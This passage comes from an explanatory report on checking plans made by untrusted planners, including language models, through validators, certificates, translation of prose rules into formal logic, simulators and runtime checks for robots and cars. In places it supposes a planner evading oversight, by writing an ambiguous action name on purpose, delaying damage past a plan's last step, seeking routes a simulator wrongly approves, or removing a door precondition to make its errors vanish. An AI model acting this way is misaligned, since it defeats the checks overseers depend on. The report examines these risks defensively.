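The planner's claim is therefore true in this domain model. If the robot had the unlock action, the checker would reject the certificate, because unlocking the ward door would lead to a state outside the set.

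The set can include states that never occur. Nine facts can change in this task, which gives 512 combinations. The formula covers 64 of them, including some in which the robot is in two rooms at once, but the robot can reach only 12. The extra states are acceptable as long as the three properties hold, and allowing them often makes the formula simpler. If the pharmacy held another 100 drugs, the number of reachable states would grow by a factor of 3¹⁰⁰, but the same formula would work.

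Eriksson and colleagues prove that a task has an inductive certificate exactly when it has no solution. If the task is unsolvable, the set of all reachable states always works as a certificate, but it may be far too large to write down. Testing the third property can also be hard if the planner may use any kind of formula, so Eriksson and colleagues use restricted forms, such as binary decision diagrams, which represent a formula as a network of yes-or-no questions.

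They modified the planner Fast Downward to produce certificates and tested it on 702 unsolvable tasks. It used two methods of estimating the distance to the goal. The planner had 30 minutes per task and the checker had four hours:

| Method | Found unsolvable, without certificates | Certificate produced | Certificate verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| hᵐᵃˣ | 212 | 136 | 123 |
| Merge-and-shrink | 223 | 191 | 155 |

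The first method produced a verified proof for 58% of the tasks that the original planner had found unsolvable, and the second for 70%. These are good results for an unoptimised prototype. The checker was a separate program, but it was not fully independent of the planner because both used the same library for decision diagrams.

### A certificate that a plan is the cheapest

Suppose that the robot may unlock doors again, and that each action costs 1. The original plan has five actions, so it costs 5. To prove that no plan is cheaper, the planner can assign each state a number that counts the work still to do:

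- 1 if the robot has yet to pick up the drug
- 1 if the ward door is locked and the robot is outside the ward
- 1 for each move that separates the robot from the ward
- 1 for putting the drug down

The number is 0 in any state where the drug is in the ward. It is 1 + 1 + 2 + 1 = 5 in the initial state, and no action lowers it by more than 1, so every plan needs at least five actions.

Dold, Helmert and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning*, turn such arguments into certificates. Their certificates use a set of pairs, each with a state and the cost so far, instead of a set of states. The set must contain the initial state with cost 0, be closed under every action when the action's cost is added, and contain no goal state with a cost below the claimed minimum. In the hospital example, the set contains every pair in which the cost so far plus the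 work still to do is at least 5.

The proofs consist of inequalities about variables that are either 0 or 1. If the variables c₀, c₁ and c₂ are the binary digits of the cost, for example, then "the cost is at least 5" becomes:

```
c₀ + 2c₁ + 4c₂ ≥ 5
```

A validator such as VAL first confirms that the plan works and calculates its cost. A separate program, VeriPB, then checks the proof that no plan has a lower cost. Dold and colleagues show how A*, a standard method for finding lowest-cost plans, can write down most of this proof as it searches, a technique they call proof logging.

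In *Formalization of Lower-Bound Certificates for Optimal Classical Planning*, Traytel (2026) proved in Isabelle that these certificates are sound. He had language models write the formal proofs, according to the published version, *Lower Bound Certificates Planning*.

*LeanPlan* describes a way to avoid producing a new certificate for each task. A language model writes a formula that estimates the work left in a task, and a proof that the formula never overestimates it. The proof covers every task in a domain. In a domain where a lift carries passengers, for example, the formula counts 2 for each waiting passenger, 1 for each passenger on board and 1 for each other floor the lift must visit. Once Lean's kernel has accepted the proof, every plan that the planner finds with the formula is guaranteed to take the least possible work.

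The guarantee applies only to tasks that meet certain assumptions, so the program tests these before planning. It rejected 3 of 1,170 test tasks and solved 348, compared with 272 for Scorpion, a leading planner of this kind. The tests also exposed a mistake in a competition task, which listed a tile as clear although a robot was standing on it. The proofs do not cover reports that a task has no solution.

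### What the evidence costs

Dold and colleagues calculate that proof logging multiplies the running time of A* by at most a constant. Measurements of other optimisation programs that use VeriPB suggest how large such a constant might be. *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)* (2025) tested a program that satisfies as many logical conditions as possible. Proof logging added 19% to the median solving time, but a tenth of the problems took more than 4.61 times as long to solve. With logging, the program failed to solve six of the 701 problems it had solved without logging.

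*Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach* (2025) reports a median overhead of 10.7% for proof logging in a different kind of optimisation. Checking the proofs took a median of 588% of the solving time, and VeriPB finished 712 of the 741 within its limit of ten hours each. A checker this slow no longer saves time, but it is still useful because it is simpler than the solver and easier to trust. Trust matters in practice, because the logging also exposed false claims of optimality, nine by the commercial solver Gurobi on four problems and four by Exact SCIP, which is designed to avoid rounding errors.

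Certificates can also become too large to check. *Solution Space Partitioning for Extremal Set Theory* (2026) proves a mathematical result by splitting the problem into parts. The certificates for the parts total 14 GB and took 33 minutes of processor time to check. Earlier researchers had estimated that a certificate for a single run would exceed 1 TB, which was too much for the checker. But the certificates do not cover the splitting, so readers have to rely on an ordinary mathematical proof that the parts make up the whole problem.

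Better engineering can't remove this limit entirely. If every unsolvable planning task had a short certificate that was quick to check, NP would equal PSPACE, which few researchers expect. If the planner reports that no plan exists but can't supply a certificate the checker can handle, people should treat the report as unproved, although it may be true.

### Correct proofs about the wrong task

A certificate proves a statement about a formal task, but people can make errors when they write that task. *The Refutation Gap* (2026) gives an example from the search for the smallest program that does a given job. To save time, the researchers wrote a formula that leaves out some programs they had argued were unnecessary to check. The certificate proves that the formula has no solution, but it does not cover the argument for leaving those programs out.

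Translation from ordinary language raises the same problem. *RPX* (2026) describes certificates that relate two mathematical versions of an optimisation problem when an AI agent has rewritten one as the other. A separate check is needed to establish whether either version matches the original description in words.

The domain model also has to be right, as it does for accepted plans. If the hospital's model left out a second entrance to the ward, the robot might not need permission to unlock doors.

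## Turning ordinary language into plans and rules a checker can read

Few hospital managers can write PDDL or temporal logic. They write their rules in ordinary prose, and many language models write their plans in prose too. A person or program has to translate both into a formal language before a validator can check the plan. Language models now do much of this translation. Translation mistakes matter as much as bugs in the validator, because the validator can only check what the translation contains.

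### Three kinds of mistake

Suppose the hospital gives this instruction: "Take the drug to the ward, and never leave it unattended while the ward door is unlocked." A correct translation has the goal at(drug, ward) and this PDDL3 rule:

```
(always (or (locked ward-door) (holding drug)))
```

A language model could get this wrong in three ways:

- **Malformed output.** The model leaves out a bracket, or writes ward_door when the task file only has ward-door.
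- **A well-formed rule with the wrong meaning.** The model adds locked(ward-door) to the goal instead of writing the rule above. The validator then accepts a plan that puts the drug down first and locks the door afterwards.
- **A formal plan that differs from the one the robot carries out.** The planner writes, "Carry the drug to the ward, leave it by the bed and lock the door." The translator puts the locking before the putting down, and the validator accepts that list. The robot then follows the prose and leaves the drug in an unlocked ward.

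Only malformed output is reliably noticed, because the parser stops with an error. If a rule is too strict or too weak, the validator can still read it and gives a verdict that is correct for the rule as written. Staff may eventually notice that a rule is too strict because the validator keeps rejecting good plans. A rule that is too weak leads to more acceptances, which nobody is likely to investigate.

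### How often the meaning survives

*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) measures how often task files that look right describe the wrong task. Its benchmark has 145,918 English task descriptions, each paired with a correct PDDL file. A parser could read 96.1% of the files GPT-4o wrote and a planner could solve 94.4%, but only 24.8% described the right task.

Two files can describe the same task even if their goals are written differently. For example, the goals at(drug, ward) and at(drug, ward) ∧ beside(ward-door, ward) are equivalent because the door never moves. Zuo and colleagues wrote a program that turns each file into a graph of objects and facts. It adds to each goal every fact that is true in all the goal states the planner could reach, then checks whether the objects can be paired so that the two graphs are identical. The program needs a correct file for comparison,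 which a hospital using a translator wouldn't have.

Dantas and colleagues still called specification the bottleneck in 2026, citing a range of 24.8% to 34.2% correct on one benchmark. Newer models do far better. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, gave models up to three attempts at each task. After each attempt, a program checked that the file was well formed, that it fitted the domain model and that a planner could find a plan that VAL accepted. A language model acting as a critic also compared the file with the description. The translator received any complaints and tried again. These are the final results on 60 Planetarium tasks, a few of which timed out for GPT-5.5:

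| Model | Given a worked example? | Passed every check | Same meaning as the correct file |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | no | 50.0% | 26.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | yes | 58.3% | 41.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | no | 100% | 93.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | yes | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | no | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | yes | 100% | 100% |

When GPT-5.5 worked without an example, all 59 of its files passed every check, including four that described a different task. The tasks in this part of the study were also fairly small, averaging about 18 facts, whereas about 80% of the files in the full Planetarium collection have more than 40.

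Tasks with durations and numbers were harder to judge. Files written by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 passed every check on 93% to 100% of these tasks, but only 7% to 25% of the files matched the reference. Many of the mismatches may be harmless, because the comparison allowed for renamed objects but not for other equivalent ways of writing a task. Some do matter, however. In one task, a rover had to collect a soil sample and recharge as few times as possible. GPT-4.1-mini left out the recharging requirement, and the critic accepted the file.

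That critic, also GPT-4.1-mini, was unreliable. Rosa and colleagues inspected 24 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with 13. Of the 12 files it had accepted, 3 were unfaithful to the description. GPT-4.1-mini's repairs could also do harm. In one set of tasks, they slightly raised the share of files that passed every check, from 40.0% to 41.7%, but lowered the share that matched the reference from 66.7% to 56.7%.

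Most of these descriptions were close to PDDL in structure, but real requests are messier. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, collected 90 goals from employees of their video game testing company. People who had never used PDDL and had not seen the domain models wrote more than half of the goals. Six models from 2025 translated 92% to 96% of the goals correctly, and only one of their 540 answers had invalid syntax.

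Of the 90 goals, 45 could not be expressed in the domain model, and the right response was to say so. Each model tested instead wrote a formal goal for two to four of them. The hospital robot's domain model has no predicate for temperature, so a model making the same mistake would translate "deliver the drug cold" as at(drug, ward). The validator would then accept a plan that delivers the drug warm.

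Translation into temporal logic also looks good on clean sentences. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) describes a system that compares LTLf formulas from several language models and uses the differences to guide the models towards a single formula. The system was right on 96.4% of one strict test set and 100% of another. But the researchers had first removed 48.43% of the benchmark data because of ambiguities and inconsistencies, and a hospital's rule book would not be filtered this way. When they tried driving laws, the main obstacle was missing vocabulary.

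### Right verdicts from wrong translations

Ramani and colleagues measured translation accuracy indirectly, by whether the translation led to the right verdict. GPT-5 turned each prose plan into a formal model of states and transitions, and the plan's goal into a temporal formula. NuSMV, a model checker, then tested whether the model satisfied the formula. On the plans for which it gave a verdict, the method reached an F1 score of 96.3%. F1 combines the share of approved plans that are valid with the share of valid plans that the method approves.

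A high score of this kind does not show that the translations are faithful, because each verdict is only a yes or a no, and an unfaithful translation can still produce the right one. About 58% of the plans were valid, so a translator that ignored every plan and always wrote a trivial model in which the goal comes true would have an F1 score of 73%.

Less extreme mistakes can also go unnoticed. Suppose a translator leaves out the fact that the hospital's doors can be locked. Its model still gives the right verdict on the robot's five-step plan, and on any other plan in which the robot unlocks the ward door before going through it. The mistake changes the verdict only when a plan omits the unlocking step, which is when the hospital needs the check. A better test would be to delete that step from a valid plan, translate the plan again and see whether the verdict changes.

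Ramani and colleagues found that some of the models GPT-5 generated passed verification without fully reflecting the plan's intended meaning. They leave generating semantically perfect models to future work.

### Guessing what the planner meant

Even malformed output can become dangerous if a program automatically corrects it. When a language model's plan in the LexiCon benchmark contains an action that doesn't exist, Mantenoglou and colleagues replace it with the valid action closest in edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one name into the other. This is reasonable in a benchmark meant to test planning rather than spelling.

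Guessing which action a misspelled name refers to could be unsafe in a hospital. Suppose the planner writes ulock(ward-door, ward), which is one letter away from both "lock" and "unlock". The validator might read the action as "lock" and accept the plan, while the robot's own software reads it as "unlock". An untrusted planner could write such a name on purpose.

The correction is safe if the robot carries out the corrected plan, because the validator checked that plan. Rejecting the malformed action is simpler and requires only another attempt.

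### Letting people review the rules

The obvious way to catch a rule with the wrong meaning is to show it to the person who asked for it. *VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) presents a planning assistant that does this. GPT-4 extracts the rules from a user's request, fits each one to a template such as "one event must come before another", and writes it in temporal logic. It then translates the formula back into prose. The user ticks the rules that are right and asks for new versions of the others. Sliders set how strictly the model checker enforces each rule. A plan that breaks a "soft" rule still counts as valid, but the user gets a warning.

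Twelve people tried VeriPlan on tasks such as escorting members of a quarrelling family to a counselling room one at a time. They rated the full system significantly higher for performance, usefulness and satisfaction than a version that didn't let them review the rules. Five gave up on that version after at most two attempts because it had misread their rules and they couldn't correct it. The study measured people's opinions of the system, so it doesn't show how many wrong rules they caught.

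The review is reliable only if the prose people see matches the formula. In one of VeriPlan's own templates, the sentence puts the children's playtime after the school pickup, but the formula requires only that both happen, in either order. If GPT-4 adds "after" when it translates the formula back into prose, because that is the natural order, the user will approve a rule that the checker doesn't enforce.

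Automated Reasoning checks, a service from Amazon Web Services, avoids this problem. It translates a company's policies into logic and then checks a chatbot's answers against them. In *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, An, Bayless and colleagues explain that the service shows non-experts each rule in structured English, which a program generates from fixed templates like "if ... then ...". The result may be stilted, but the program can't add a word that the formula doesn't justify. People still have to read every rule and notice what is missing, which An and colleagues acknowledge is hard when many complex rules interact.

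VeriPlan also has GPT-4 translate the plan into the model checker's language, and the user never reviews that translation. If it contains an error, the checker could evaluate the wrong plan even though the user approved every rule.

### Showing what a rule allows

People may find it easier to judge an example than a formula. The hospital could show its manager two traces, one in which the robot puts the drug down before locking the door and one in which it locks the door first. If the manager objects to the first trace but the translated rule allows it, the rule is too weak.

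There is some evidence that this kind of help works. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) presents PolicySummarizer, a tool that produces a readable description of which requests a cloud access policy allows. A language model simplifies the description, but the tool keeps the simpler version only if it matches the real set of allowed requests closely enough. In a user study, the tool raised people's accuracy on the hardest part of reviewing policy changes from 39% to 93%.

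Amazon's service also produces examples. An and colleagues describe a park that charges $50 for admission, or 75% of that in the low season. Seniors get a discount, and visitors can pay part of the fee with credit that costs 60 cents per dollar. A chatbot tells a senior that $35.40 is not enough to visit in the low season. The service reports that this doesn't follow from the policy, and gives a counterexample in which the visitor buys $15 of credit for $9, which brings the cost of the visit, with tax, to just under $35.34. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 had both rated the chatbot's answer correct.

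Only the park can say whether it meant to let visitors save money this way. If it didn't, there is a mistake in the policy or its translation. Amazon's service can generate such examples systematically from the formal rules. In *Instantiation-Based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks Using Language Models and Logical Solvers*, a language model proposes the examples and a solver tests the translation against them. If the model has misread the original sentence, its examples may repeat the error.

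### Comparing several translations

Another remedy is to translate the same sentence several times and look for differences. Amazon's service has three language models translate each claim, and a solver tests whether the results agree in meaning. By default it approves a claim only if all three agree. An and colleagues tested it on 1,131 claims that followed from a policy and 558 that did not:

| Method | Wrongly approved, of 558 | Correctly approved, of 1,131 |
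|---|---|---|
| Three translations, all must agree | 10 (1.8%) | 169 (14.9%) |
| One translation | 27 (4.8%) | 317 (28.0%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 judging directly, with extended thinking | 49 (8.8%) | 622 (55.0%) |

An and colleagues describe the first method as 99.4% sound, meaning that wrong approvals made up 0.6% of all its decisions. This is much weaker than the soundness of a validator with a proof, which accepts no invalid plans. A service that never approved anything would be 100% sound by this definition. The strictest method approved 179 claims, of which 10, or about one in 18, were wrong. It also rejected 85% of the good claims. For oversight, rejecting good claims is safer than approving wrong ones, but staff who see most of their good plans rejected will be tempted to loosen the settings.

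Agreement is also only indirect evidence that a translation is correct. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett translate a sentence into logic, back into prose and into logic again, then test whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they aren't, at least one step went wrong. But suppose the first step turns the hospital's instruction into "the door is locked at the end". If the other two steps are accurate, they will reproduce that wrong formula, and the test will find no difference.

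Acar and Goldweber (2026), in *Safe Autoformalization*, make better use of disagreement. Their method, also from Amazon Web Services, arranges the candidate translations by logical strength. For the hospital's instruction about unattended drugs, the candidates might be:

1. The ward door is always locked.
2. The ward door is locked whenever the robot isn't holding the drug.
3. The ward door is locked at the end.

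A solver works out that, among plans that deliver the drug, each rule implies the next. The method then starts from the strongest rule and asks a language model, one step at a time, whether the extra plans that the next rule allows would still obey the instruction. Rule 2 adds plans that open the door while the robot is holding the drug, and these still obey the instruction. Rule 3 adds plans that leave the drug in an unlocked ward for a while, which breaks the instruction, so the method chooses rule 2.

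If the language model wrongly answered "no" at the first step, the hospital would be left with rule 1, which makes delivery impossible but lets no bad plan through. Acar and Goldweber proved, and checked in Lean, that only a wrong "yes" can make the chosen rule too weak.

Experts judged the method's results on 20 security requirements. It never chose a rule that was too weak, whereas taking the most common translation did so in 25% of cases. Asking the same language model about each candidate separately, without the ordering, also gave unsafe results in 25% of cases and rejected every candidate in another 30%. In a further 152 cases, people inspected the choices that a language model flagged as suspicious and confirmed that three were too weak. There may be more among the unflagged cases.

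The method also produces a formula for the cases that the candidates leave unsettled. If the hospital had written only "keep the drug secure", these might be the plans in which the robot stands next to the drug while the door is unlocked. A person still has to decide how the rule applies to these cases.

### Having the planner write what the robot executes

The hospital can avoid translating the plan. In tests by Corrêa and colleagues, frontier models wrote PDDL plans directly, some with hundreds of steps. The hospital could require the planner to submit its plan in the format the robot's controller uses, then send the same file to the validator and the controller, so there would be no separate prose version for the robot to follow.

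People may still want a description they can read. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), language models write the domain model and the task file, a conventional planner finds a plan, and a language model then describes the plan in prose. With GPT-5.4, this method solved 90% to 100% of the tasks in four sets from PlanBench. If a robot carried out the formal plan, a mistake in the description could mislead a reader but would not change what the robot did.

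However, no person reviews the domain model in that system, and the language models revise it in response to errors. If the hospital robot's planner failed because of a locked door, a language model could eliminate the error by removing the precondition that the door must be unlocked. The validator would then accept a plan that is valid under the revised model but that the robot can't carry out.

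A domain model written by a language model may also define different actions from the ones the robot's controller accepts. *PDDLCoder* (2026) describes a system that has to convert its finished plans into the actions of the environment that will run them. If the language model defines unlock(door) but the controller takes unlock(door, room), some program has to fill in the room, and that translation can also go wrong. It is safer for people to write one list of actions that matches the controller and have every planner use it.

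This remedy doesn't help with the rules, which still begin as prose. Someone at the hospital has to confirm what each rule means, and none of these methods can translate a rule that nobody thought to write.

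## When the world departs from the checker's model

A validator's acceptance means that a plan works in the domain model. The plan works in the hospital only if the real robot, doors and people behave as the model predicts. The robot's delivery could go wrong in at least five ways even though a sound validator accepted the plan:

| Problem with the model | What happens in the hospital |
|---|---|
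| Missing precondition | The ward door is unlocked, but a trolley behind it stops it from opening. |
| Omitted effect | Opening the ward door lets a confused patient wander out. |
| Outside event | A nurse locks the ward door again before the robot goes through it. |
| Stale observation | The task file puts the drug in the pharmacy, but a pharmacist moved it ten minutes ago. |
| Drifting value | The robot's wheels slip a little at each turn, so its estimate of its own position is half a metre out by the time it reaches the ward. |

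In all five rows, the model's constraints are looser than the hospital's, so the validator accepts a bad plan. A model that was too strict would only make the validator reject some good plans.

### Why no action description is complete

The hospital could deal with the trolley by adding a precondition, not blocked(ward-door). But the robot also can't get through if the hinges have seized, if the floor is wet and its wheels spin, or if a child is holding the door shut. However many conditions somebody lists for an action, it would still fail in some other circumstances. Researchers in artificial intelligence call this the qualification problem.

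The ramification problem is the same difficulty with effects. An action changes some things directly and others indirectly, and the indirect changes depend on the circumstances. When the robot moves, whatever it is holding moves too. The hospital's model handles this case because the drug has no location of its own while the robot is holding it. If the robot carried a tray with a patient's notes on it and a cup of coffee on the notes, somebody would have to write rules for all three, including one for how the coffee could spill on the notes when the robot brakes hard.

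PDDL makes omitted effects easy to overlook, because any fact that an action's effects don't include stays as it was. If the model has a fact for the patient's location, the validator still records the patient as in the ward after the door opens, instead of marking the location as unknown.

Modellers usually include only what normally matters. This works well for normal plans, but a capable planner may find an unusual one, such as having the robot wait in front of a fire exit.

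### Testing a domain model

*Validation and verification issues in a timeline-based planning system* (Cesta, Finzi and colleagues, 2010) describes tests of the model behind MrSPOCK, a program that drafts three-month plans for Mars Express, a European spacecraft orbiting Mars. The model requires each maintenance period to last 90 minutes and to coincide with the part of the orbit farthest from the planet. Scientific observations last 36 to 68 minutes and must take place near the closest point.

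One way to test such a model is to generate many plans from it and look for bad ones. Engineers checked hundreds of plans by hand for Remote Agent, an early NASA program for controlling a spacecraft. Cesta and colleagues call manual checking slow, expensive and error-prone. It also can't prove that no errors remain, even though it can find some.

The other way is to translate the domain model into the language of a model checker and use the checker to search for any plan the model allows that breaks a given rule. For Mars Express, one rule was that a transmission to Earth must eventually follow every observation. If the checker finds such a plan, it returns it as an example, and the modeller can correct the model. This method covers every state the model can reach, but the number of states can grow exponentially with the size of the model, so it suits only models of moderate size.

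Both methods compare the model with what its writers expect, not with the world. A model checker would confirm that an unlocked door in the hospital's model stays unlocked until the robot locks it. This is true of the model but false in the real hospital, where nurses with keys can also lock the door. Staff could find such errors by comparing the predicted state with sensor readings after every real delivery, but only for situations that had already come up.

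### Outside events and small changes in timing

A modeller who knows about an outside event can include it in a PDDL+ model, and VAL will work out when it happens. Some of VAL's conventions affect what it means for VAL to accept a plan. Howey and colleagues point out that no event can occur in the initial state, because an event occurs only when its condition becomes true. If a kitchen already has a gas leak and a lit match when the plan begins, VAL predicts no explosion.

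VAL tests the goal after the last event that follows the plan's final action. If a robot leaves a tap running and the bath overflows an hour later, a plan whose goal is a dry floor fails. Howey and colleagues mention another view, that a plan has usefully succeeded if the event that spoils it comes much later. VAL's stricter rule seems better for oversight, since an untrusted planner could otherwise delay the damage until after the plan's last action.

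Howey and colleagues also give an example in which success depends on the timing of a single action. A plan has to drain a tank almost completely without letting it run dry, because a dry tank might rust. The flow increases for 25 units of time, starting at time 5. At time 86 it starts to decrease at the same rate, until it stops. The decrease starts slightly too late, and the tank runs dry.

The amount drained is the peak flow multiplied by the time between the start of the increase and the start of the decrease. Suppose the tank holds 500 litres, the increase starts at time 5, the flow peaks at 6.25 litres per unit of time, and at most 10 litres may remain. Starting the decrease at time 86 would drain 81 × 6.25 = 506.25 litres, which is more than the tank holds. Starting it at time 84 drains 493.75 litres and leaves 6.25. The plan is valid if the decrease starts at or after time 83.4 and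 before time 85.

A plan that starts the decrease at time 84.9 is valid in the model, but a delay of 0.1 would make it fail. A simple test is to shift the plan's times by as much as the real machine might be early or late, then validate it again. A plan that starts the decrease at time 84.2 stays valid under any error smaller than 0.8 in either direction. Testing the two extremes is enough here because each extra delay drains more liquid. When several actions interact, a plan may fail at some combination of delays between the extremes, and a random sample could miss that combination. Cesta and colleagues mention research that instead uses timed automata (state machines with clocks) to validate plans whose timing is uncertain.

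### Two drives on Mars

On 8 and 10 December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover drove 210 and 246 metres across Mars on routes planned by Claude, Anthropic's language model. A signal takes about 20 minutes to reach Mars, so nobody on Earth can stop the rover in time if it heads towards a hazard. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) therefore had to find any mistakes before sending the commands.

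According to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), the planning used orbital images and data on the ground's slope. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that Claude joined ten-metre segments into a path, criticised and revised its own work, and wrote the commands in the rover's command language. The path consisted of waypoints, fixed locations where the rover takes up a new set of instructions.

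The engineers then ran the commands through a "digital twin", a virtual copy of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables. JPL says this was to ensure that the commands were fully compatible with the rover's flight software. Anthropic describes a broader check, saying the simulation also projected the rover's positions and predicted hazards along the route. The difference matters because commands that are compatible with the software can still send the rover into a boulder.

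People also reviewed the routes. JPL's article describes a route made "without the input of human route planners", but that can apply only to the draft, because Anthropic reports that the engineers made minor changes. Pictures from the ground, which Claude had not seen, showed the sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor more clearly, so the rover's drivers divided the route there more finely. The reviewers could improve on Claude's plan because they had another source of information about the terrain.

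The rover chose parts of its route with AutoNav, which steers around obstacles between waypoints but has only the view from the rover's position and can't plan far ahead. JPL's map of the second drive shows the planned and actual routes as separate lines. The engineers had therefore approved the waypoints and a system for driving between them, rather than the exact route.

A simulator with half a million variables is a large checker. Its trusted base includes models of the rover and its software, and its users trust it because they use it every day, not because it has been proved correct. That may be reasonable when the planner isn't adversarial and experienced drivers review its work. It would be riskier with a planner that searched for routes the simulator wrongly approves, and proposals for much larger models of the world carry the same risk. Two successful drives also give little evidence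 of how often the simulator would miss a hazard like the sand trap where an earlier rover, Spirit, got permanently stuck in 2009.

### Allowing for everything other drivers may lawfully do

Unlike rocks on Mars, people in hospitals and on roads move in ways nobody can predict exactly. PDDL+ events don't capture this uncertainty, because an event happens as soon as its condition becomes true, whereas a nurse may or may not lock a door. A checker can instead allow for everything the nurse might do.

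Pek, Koschi and Althoff (2019), in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, apply this idea to cars. Their checker sits between the planner, which may be a machine-learning system that nobody has verified, and the controller that steers and brakes. It repeats these steps every time the planner proposes a path:

1. Calculate, for each road user in view, every place it could lawfully occupy at each moment over the next few seconds.
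2. Keep the first part of the proposed path, up to a point from which the car can still brake or swerve to safety.
3. Attach an emergency path that starts at that point and brings the car to a safe state, such as a standstill.
4. Check that the area the car might occupy never overlaps with the area that any other road user might occupy at the same moment.
5. Let the car follow the combined path if it passes. Otherwise, keep the car on the last path that passed, including its emergency ending.

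In symbols, the fourth step requires O_car(t) ∩ O_others(t) = ∅ for every time *t*, where each O is a set of possible positions. The car's set includes deviations caused by noisy sensors and imperfect steering.

The checker examines only the first part of the proposed path because the area that other road users might reach grows quickly. After several seconds, that area could cover the entire road, and the checker would reject nearly every path. Most planned paths are safe for a short time, though, and by the end of that time the checker has new measurements.

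If the assumptions hold, the car's safety follows by induction. The car starts at a standstill, which counts as safe. From then on it always has a verified path that ends safely, which it can follow whenever a new path fails the check. A separate memory holds the emergency path, so the car can still use it if the checker's computer breaks down. The prototype modules had only a few thousand lines of code and took 14 to 16 milliseconds per check in two scenarios.

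Part of the calculation is the distance the car has to keep from a vehicle in front. If the car travels at speed *v*, can brake at *a* and reacts after time *δ*, and the vehicle ahead travels at speed *w* and can brake at *b*, which is at least *a*, the minimum distance is:

```
v²/(2a) − w²/(2b) + vδ
```

The first term is the car's braking distance, the second is the other vehicle's, and the third is how far the car travels before it reacts. With both vehicles travelling at 13.9 metres per second (50 km/h), *a* = 4 m/s², *b* = 5 m/s² and *δ* = 0.3 seconds, the required gap is 9.0 metres. If the vehicle ahead can actually brake at 8 m/s², the car needs 16.2 metres. A checker with the wrong value for *b* could therefore approve a gap that is 7 metres too short, even though its calculation is correct.

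### What the road tests found

Pek and Althoff (2020), in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, tested this approach in 127 drives with a BMW, which stayed safe in all of them. In one experiment they used a malicious planner that chose random speeds and swung the car from side to side. The planner drove the BMW towards a foam car without reacting to it, and the emergency path stopped the BMW just in front of it. In other tests the BMW swerved to avoid a foam pedestrian and a simulated vehicle that cut in.

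The test with the malicious planner is good evidence that safety did not depend on the planner being benign. But the planner's movements were random, so the test does not show what would happen if a planner searched for weaknesses in the checker.

Pek and Althoff also recorded four drives by a human on a 17-kilometre route near Munich and ran the checker on the data afterwards. In the drive with the most alarms, the checker made 6,157 attempts to find a safe path and failed 101 times. These were the reasons:

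| Reason for the alarm | Number | Pek and Althoff's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| The driver was too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | justified |
| Sensor data were too uncertain | 18 | justified |
| A pedestrian suddenly entered the road | 3 | justified |
| The model lacked right-of-way rules | 33 | false alarm |
| The software for calculating paths failed | 14 | false alarm |
| A vehicle left the area covered by the map | 7 | false alarm |

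The 33 alarms about right of way occurred because the checker's model lacked right-of-way rules. The checker was too cautious as a result, since it guarded against turns that other drivers should not have made. The longest false alarm would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by about 30%. The study measured how often the checker would interfere in ordinary traffic, not how often it would miss a danger.

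### The assumption of lawful behaviour

Pek and colleagues initially assume that other vehicles don't reverse in their lane, that they change only into lanes with the same direction of travel, and that they stop accelerating at a set speed. If a vehicle violates one of these assumptions, the checker drops it for that vehicle. This helps with a car that is already driving the wrong way, but it may come too late for one that suddenly swerves across the centre line.

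It is hard to check a car's plan without assuming something about how other drivers will behave. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022) considers the extreme case in which every other driver wants to hit the car. In dense traffic, the car would then probably have a collision every few seconds, whatever it did.

This assumption weakens the meaning of "safe". Pek and Althoff say that if a collision still happens, one can show that somebody else broke the traffic rules. That would help in court, but it wouldn't protect the passengers from the crash. People also break traffic rules often, as the BMW's own driver did by following too closely. The model also sets limits on what people can physically do. In these tests it capped pedestrians' speed at 2 metres per second, but a running child can be faster than that.

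The checker's code can also be wrong. According to the 2025 survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, researchers have proved some traffic-rule checkers correct, but simpler, unproved versions are standard in practice.

### Checking a language model's driving decisions

Later work from the same university shows how much the verdict depends on the model of other drivers. In *SanDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025), GPT-4o read a description of the traffic and ranked three actions, such as "decelerate and follow the lane". A program turned each action into an LTLf formula and tested whether the car could carry it out without a collision. The car took the highest-ranked action that passed, or braked hard as a fail-safe if none did.

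GPT-4o took 5.56 seconds on average, and the check took 0.033 seconds. Checking all 12 possible combinations of actions was faster than waiting for GPT-4o. Finding a safe action therefore did not require the language model, although it might choose a more sensible one.

Lin and colleagues then tested the system on simulated highways, with 30 runs in each of three settings. They compared it with DiLu, a language-model driver without a formal check. These are the shares of runs that ended without a collision when the check did not include traffic rules:

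| System | Four lanes, lighter traffic | Four lanes, denser traffic | Five lanes, denser traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 93.3% | 53.3% | 76.7% |
| Check against the most likely movements of other cars | 83.3% | 73.3% | 83.3% |
| Check against all movements the model allows | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The second and third systems used the same language model and the same method of checking, and differed only in what the checker assumed about other cars. The car crashed in up to 27% of runs under one set of assumptions and in none under the other. However, the simulated drivers followed a simple program, so the absence of crashes is little evidence of how the car would fare around reckless human drivers.

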